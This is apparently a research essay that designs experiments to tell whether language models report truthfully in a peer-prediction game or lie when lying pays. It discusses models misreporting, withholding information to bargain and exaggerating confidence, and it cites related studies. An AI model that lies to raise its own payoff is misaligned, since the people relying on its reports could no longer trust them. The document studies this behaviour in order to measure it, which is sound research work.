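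Players in the candy game with a flat payment are in a similar position to these senders. Their reports do not affect their own pay, so their only reason to tell the truth is that they were asked to report the candy. The results of Yadav and colleagues suggest that some models may not do what they are asked when their pay does not depend on it. But withholding a fact is different from stating a false one, and a model that withholds information to bargain might still report its candy correctly.

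### Predictions for the candy game

These predictions assume that a player understands the payments and wants to earn as much as possible. Under output agreement, most of the change should come when the experimenter replaces the assurance with the rule in words, because that is enough to work out that players who all give the same constant answer always match. The formula and the table can only make this easier to notice. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, a player has no reason to prefer a constant answer to the truth, however fully the rule is explained, unless she expects most of her informative peers to invert their reports. If a fuller explanation led to more constant answers under this rule, the players would have misunderstood it, or something other than expected pay would have influenced them.

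We don't know whether language models would behave this way. The confidence study makes it plausible that many models, if given a list of equilibria, would give constant answers under output agreement and truthful ones under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. But exaggerating confidence is a matter of degree, while misreporting a candy is an outright lie, and a model may refuse to tell one even when it knows that lying would increase its payment.

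The effect of a bare assurance on models is also unknown. The human results and the school-admissions task suggest it could increase honesty, but in the school-admissions task the models also received a reason they could check. A capable model that knows the rule might notice that the assurance is only conditionally true under output agreement. It could then ignore the assurance or take it as a sign that its peers will be truthful, which would make truth its best reply.

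## How could an experiment separate equilibrium play from habitual honesty?

A model that receives MM and reports MM may simply be answering honestly, or it may have worked out that MM earns more against truthful peers. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs a game in which the honest report is not the one that earns more. The design below is a proposal for such a test, although several parts of it come from experiments on other games.

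### Reversing the incentive

The closest precedent is an experiment with human players. In *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, Guillen and Veszteg (2019) asked 209 students in Tokyo to rank four schools, with computers playing the other three applicants. They used two standard procedures under which an honest ranking is always best. They also wrote a reversed version of each, changing little more than "highest" to "lowest" in the instructions, so that the best choice was to submit one's true ranking in reverse order.

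| Procedure | Honest ranking, standard version | Honest ranking, reversed version | Upside-down ranking, reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 68% | 31% | 16% |
| Top trading cycles | 46% | 22% | 26% |

Many students were honest even when it cost them money. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that roughly half of the honesty under the standard procedures came from people following the obvious default. Each student made only one decision, so the experiment could not show which individuals were honest by default. A language model can face both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of one while playing the other.

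Some models change their reports when the rule changes. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank options under five procedures. The models were honest nearly 100 per cent of the time under two procedures that make honesty safe. They often misreported under the Boston procedure, where a false ranking can help, and those that did often got a better match. But a ranking can be seen as a request, whereas misreporting a candy means making a false statement about what the player saw.

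### A prior that makes the truth unprofitable

In the candy game, an experimenter can reverse the incentive by changing two numbers. Suppose the two types of house are still equally likely, but the chance of MM is 0.1 at one and 0.4 at the other. A child now gets MM a quarter of the time. If she does, the probability that she is at the second type of house rises to 0.8, and the probability that her peer also holds MM is

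0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34.

Under output agreement, truth is no longer an equilibrium, because a child whose peers are truthful earns 0.67 on average by telling the truth and 0.75 by always saying GB. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, truth is still an equilibrium, because it earns 0.045 and constant reports earn 0. A model that seeks the payment should therefore change its reports when the rule changes, while a habitually honest one should keep telling the truth.

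One rule is also longer and harder to apply than the other, and that alone might change a model's reports. To check this, the experimenter can test each rule with each set of probabilities. The table shows the better report for a player who holds MM and has truthful peers, along with the expected payment for each report.

| Rule | Chance of MM 0.2 or 0.7 | Chance of MM 0.1 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | MM (0.589 against 0.411) | GB (0.66 against 0.34) |
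| Dasgupta–Ghosh | MM (0.139 against −0.139) | MM (0.09 against −0.09) |

A payoff-seeking model that knows its peers are truthful should lie in only one of the four cases. The prompts in the top row differ only in two numbers, so confusion about the rule cannot explain a switch from MM to GB.

The rows also differ in the amounts at stake. In the skewed game, the better report earns 0.32 more than the worse one under output agreement and 0.18 more under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. Multiplying all the Dasgupta–Ghosh payments by 16/9 would make these differences equal without changing which report is best. To test whether the size of the numbers matters by itself, the experimenter can rescale all the payments, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) did by multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10.

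An experiment could copy the reversed school procedures even more closely by paying players for *differing* from a truthful peer. With the original probabilities, inverted reports would then earn 0.63, truthful ones 0.37, and constant ones 0.55 or 0.45. Habit or a preference for one word is unlikely to produce inversion, so a model that inverted its reports under this rule and told the truth when paid for matching would almost certainly be responding to the payment.

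### Measuring the strategy

The basic measurement is again the pair of probabilities that defines a strategy, the chance of reporting MM after seeing MM and after seeing GB. Each of the four pure strategies has a different pair, such as (1, 0) for truthful play and (0, 0) for always reporting GB. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) uses a more general version, a table of report probabilities for each signal. Reporting at random in proportion to the prior, an uninformative strategy that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) mentions, would be (0.25, 0.25) in the skewed game.

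Gao and colleagues needed a hidden Markov model to infer people's strategies, but an experimenter can put a language model in the same situation hundreds of times and estimate the probability of each action, as *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) does. With 100 conversations for each candy, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. In one-round conversations, the model sees only one candy, so the experimenter can show MM half the time even though the prior makes it rarer.

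The analysis should keep every answer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which studies whether models break public promises, runs each scenario five times and counts only the majority decision. In the candy game, that method would usually make a model that lies 40 per cent of the time look truthful. Its prompt also tells models to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". That instruction could cause lying, so the experimenter should leave it out or test its effect separately.

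Four kinds of player would produce these results in the skewed game with truthful peers:

| Player | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Honest by habit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Seeks the payment and calculates correctly | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Seeks the payment but thinks peers usually hold the same candy | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Always prefers the word "GB" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The strategy alone cannot separate the honest player from the one who miscalculates. Real models can also make similar choices through different processes. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training. The two versions made almost the same choices in 144 simple games. But once the researchers had accounted for the actual payoffs, the strength of an internal signal for the payoff helped predict the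 choice only in the trained version.

### Does the model know which report pays?

The experimenter can ask the model how likely its peer is to report MM. In the skewed game, a player who holds MM and has truthful peers should answer 34 per cent. If the model answers 60 per cent and reports MM, it may be seeking the payment but acting on a mistaken belief. If it answers 34 per cent and still reports MM, it is giving up 0.32 on average.

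A player's belief may also differ because it expects its peers to behave differently. If it expects between about 24 and 36 per cent of them to always say MM and the rest to be truthful, telling the truth is its best reply even in the skewed game under output agreement. Without the belief question, an experimenter would mistake a player with this expectation for an honest one.

The model should be asked for its prediction in a separate conversation, because making a prediction may change how it plays. Even then, a gap between its belief and its report does not prove honesty. Sobotka and colleagues found that models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games by acting optimally on the beliefs researchers decoded from their internal activity. Most of those games gave the models no reason to sacrifice earnings for honesty, so the models had simply failed to turn their information into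 the best action.

One more condition would separate this failure from honesty. The experimenter shows the model the same candy and the same probabilities, but asks it to *guess* what its truthful peer will report and pays it for a correct guess. The payments are the same as under output agreement, but guessing GB isn't a lie. If a model holding MM guesses GB but reports MM, it can work out which answer pays better, and something about reporting stops it from giving that answer. If it says MM both times, it has probably failed to work out the better answer.

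A comprehension check serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the experimenter from mistaking a player who doesn't understand the game for an honest one. Guillen and Veszteg warn that the usual quizzes test only a superficial understanding of the instructions. A player can calculate the result of an example without seeing what it implies for her own choice. The check should therefore ask which report earns more against a specified peer, as well as what the players earn if both say GB.

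*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used such a check in a game where a sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver wants to guess the number, but the sender wants the guess to be slightly too high. In theory, the sender should reveal only a broad range containing the number. The eight models tested usually stated the number plus the amount by which they wanted the guess to exceed it. Like an inverted report, this message is false but fully informative. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

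Outside the game, the reasoning models correctly stated what both players wanted in 41 of 45 tests, so they had not misunderstood the goals. But the experiment does not show that they would reveal their information when doing so lowered their payoff, because the receiver had learned to correct for the exaggeration, and the vague messages that the theory predicts would have earned the sender less. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next run a game in which vague messages earn the sender more. The skewed candy game under output agreement would be a test of this kind.

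Prompts can also test whether a model is calculating or merely complying. When told how many ranges the best vague strategy contained, some models stated the correct ranges. When given an impossible number instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated the correct ranges in 9 to 35 per cent of messages, while the other models almost never did. In the candy game, the prompt could include another player's advice to make the less profitable report. If a model follows both good and bad advice, its choices are not evidence that it understands the payments.

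### Scripted peers

A player's best report depends on what she expects of others, and an experimenter can fix this by using scripted peers and describing the script. The tipping points of the original candy game suggest where to test. The prompt could say, for example, that 5 of 100 possible peers always say GB and the other 95 are truthful. Under output agreement, the expected payments would be:

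| Own candy | Scripted peers who are not truthful | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 5% always say GB | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| MM | 25% always say GB | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GB | 15% always say MM | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GB | 35% always say MM | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A payoff-seeking model should tell the truth in the first and third rows and lie in the other two. The profitable lie is GB in one of those two rows and MM in the other, so a preference for either word cannot produce the whole pattern. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, telling the truth earns more than lying in every row.

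*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used scripted offers, which revealed differences between models that averages would have hidden. In the game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. In a modified version, rejecting always earned the second player 40 points, so a payoff-seeking player should reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, a reasoning model, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37 but rejected 30 and below, which is close to what people do in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

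Scripted peers test whether a model chooses the best reply, but an equilibrium requires every player to do so at once. The experimenter therefore also needs to have models play one another, measure their average strategy, and check whether it is a best reply to itself. Suppose models playing the original game under output agreement average (0.7, 0.05). A player holding MM then has a 43 per cent chance of matching by saying MM and a 57 per cent chance by saying GB. Most of the reports are true, but the group is not in equilibrium, because players who truthfully report MM score lower on average than they would by saying GB.

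### Names, order and memory

If a model is just as truthful under a flat payment as under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the experimenter has no reason to credit the rule for the truthfulness. Flat-payment players should see the same information about peers as the other players, which they did not in the human experiment, and the instructions should state the payment rule equally explicitly in every condition.

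Swapping the order of the answers keeps the experimenter from mistaking a position bias for a constant strategy. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such effects were uncommon, as changes that only affected presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, but they can be large enough to ruin a test with two possible answers. Ferraz and colleagues presented every game in four counterbalanced forms. The candy game also needs four forms, because either candy can be listed first and either can be the common one. When the chances of MM are 0.9 and 0.6, GB becomes the rare candy, and the profitable lie under output agreement is to report MM.

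In group games, each player should see the possible answers in its own random order. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, the models agreed at once when they all saw the names in the same order, which Bin Tareaf initially attributed to their remembering earlier experiments. With separate random orders, most groups still agreed, but they took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

Invented signal names remove the influence of a famous brand or a familiar story. According to *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the words "Prisoner's Dilemma" can activate a mechanism inside a model that suppresses equilibrium play, and that neutral labels do not. But new names alone do not rule out memory of the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised disguised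 versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim from the rules alone, although less often when the disguise was heavier. The models tested by Hoshino and colleagues named procedures and their best strategies even though the prompts named neither.

The candy game and its results have been public since 2014, so they may be in a model's training data. Changing the game's probabilities guards against this better than changing its names. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on freshly drawn payoffs for this reason, and an experimenter could draw new probabilities for each conversation. A model that has only memorized that peer prediction is supposed to reward honesty would tell the truth in the skewed game under output agreement, even though honesty is not rewarded there.

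Asking models whether they recognise the game is useful but not decisive. In Bin Tareaf's study, recognition did not predict behaviour.

### Partners, rounds and bonus tasks

Comparing copies of one model with mixed groups helps separate the effects of a shared way of thinking from responses to a peer's expected behaviour. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that copies with different private information still share a prior, while different models may also have different beliefs. Copies may also choose a constant answer because they expect their peer to follow the same strategy. Ferraz and colleagues cite work by Meulemans and colleagues in which such reasoning led agents to cooperate with similar partners in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Pairing a model with a scripted peer that is plainly not a copy removes this reason to lie.

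In a one-round game, the model has no earlier results to learn from. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the experimenter cannot tell a considered policy from a reflex, as *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) notes about models playing card games without memory. When models in that study could remember earlier hands, they repeated the same action less often in 9 of 13 testable cases. Repeating the candy game with feedback would show whether a truthful model starts to lie after losing money or a lying one returns to the truth. Giving the model a new partner in every round, as Gao and colleagues proposed for people, would rule out lies meant to influence a peer.

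Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, the experimenter must also hide which house is the bonus task. In the skewed game, a player who knows the bonus house can earn 0.50 against a truthful peer by reporting GB there and MM at her penalty house, about eleven times what she would earn by telling the truth. An experimenter who accidentally revealed the bonus house could wrongly conclude that a payoff-seeking model had failed to understand a rule that rewards honesty.

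Showing all the houses in one prompt also lets a model's report on one house depend on the others. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) distinguishes players who use the same strategy for every task from those whose reports may depend on all their signals together. A model that has just reported three GBs might report MM for variety, and the two-number measurement would count this as random lying. Asking about each house in a separate conversation prevents this, as long as the prompt still explains that the payment also depends on reports about other houses.
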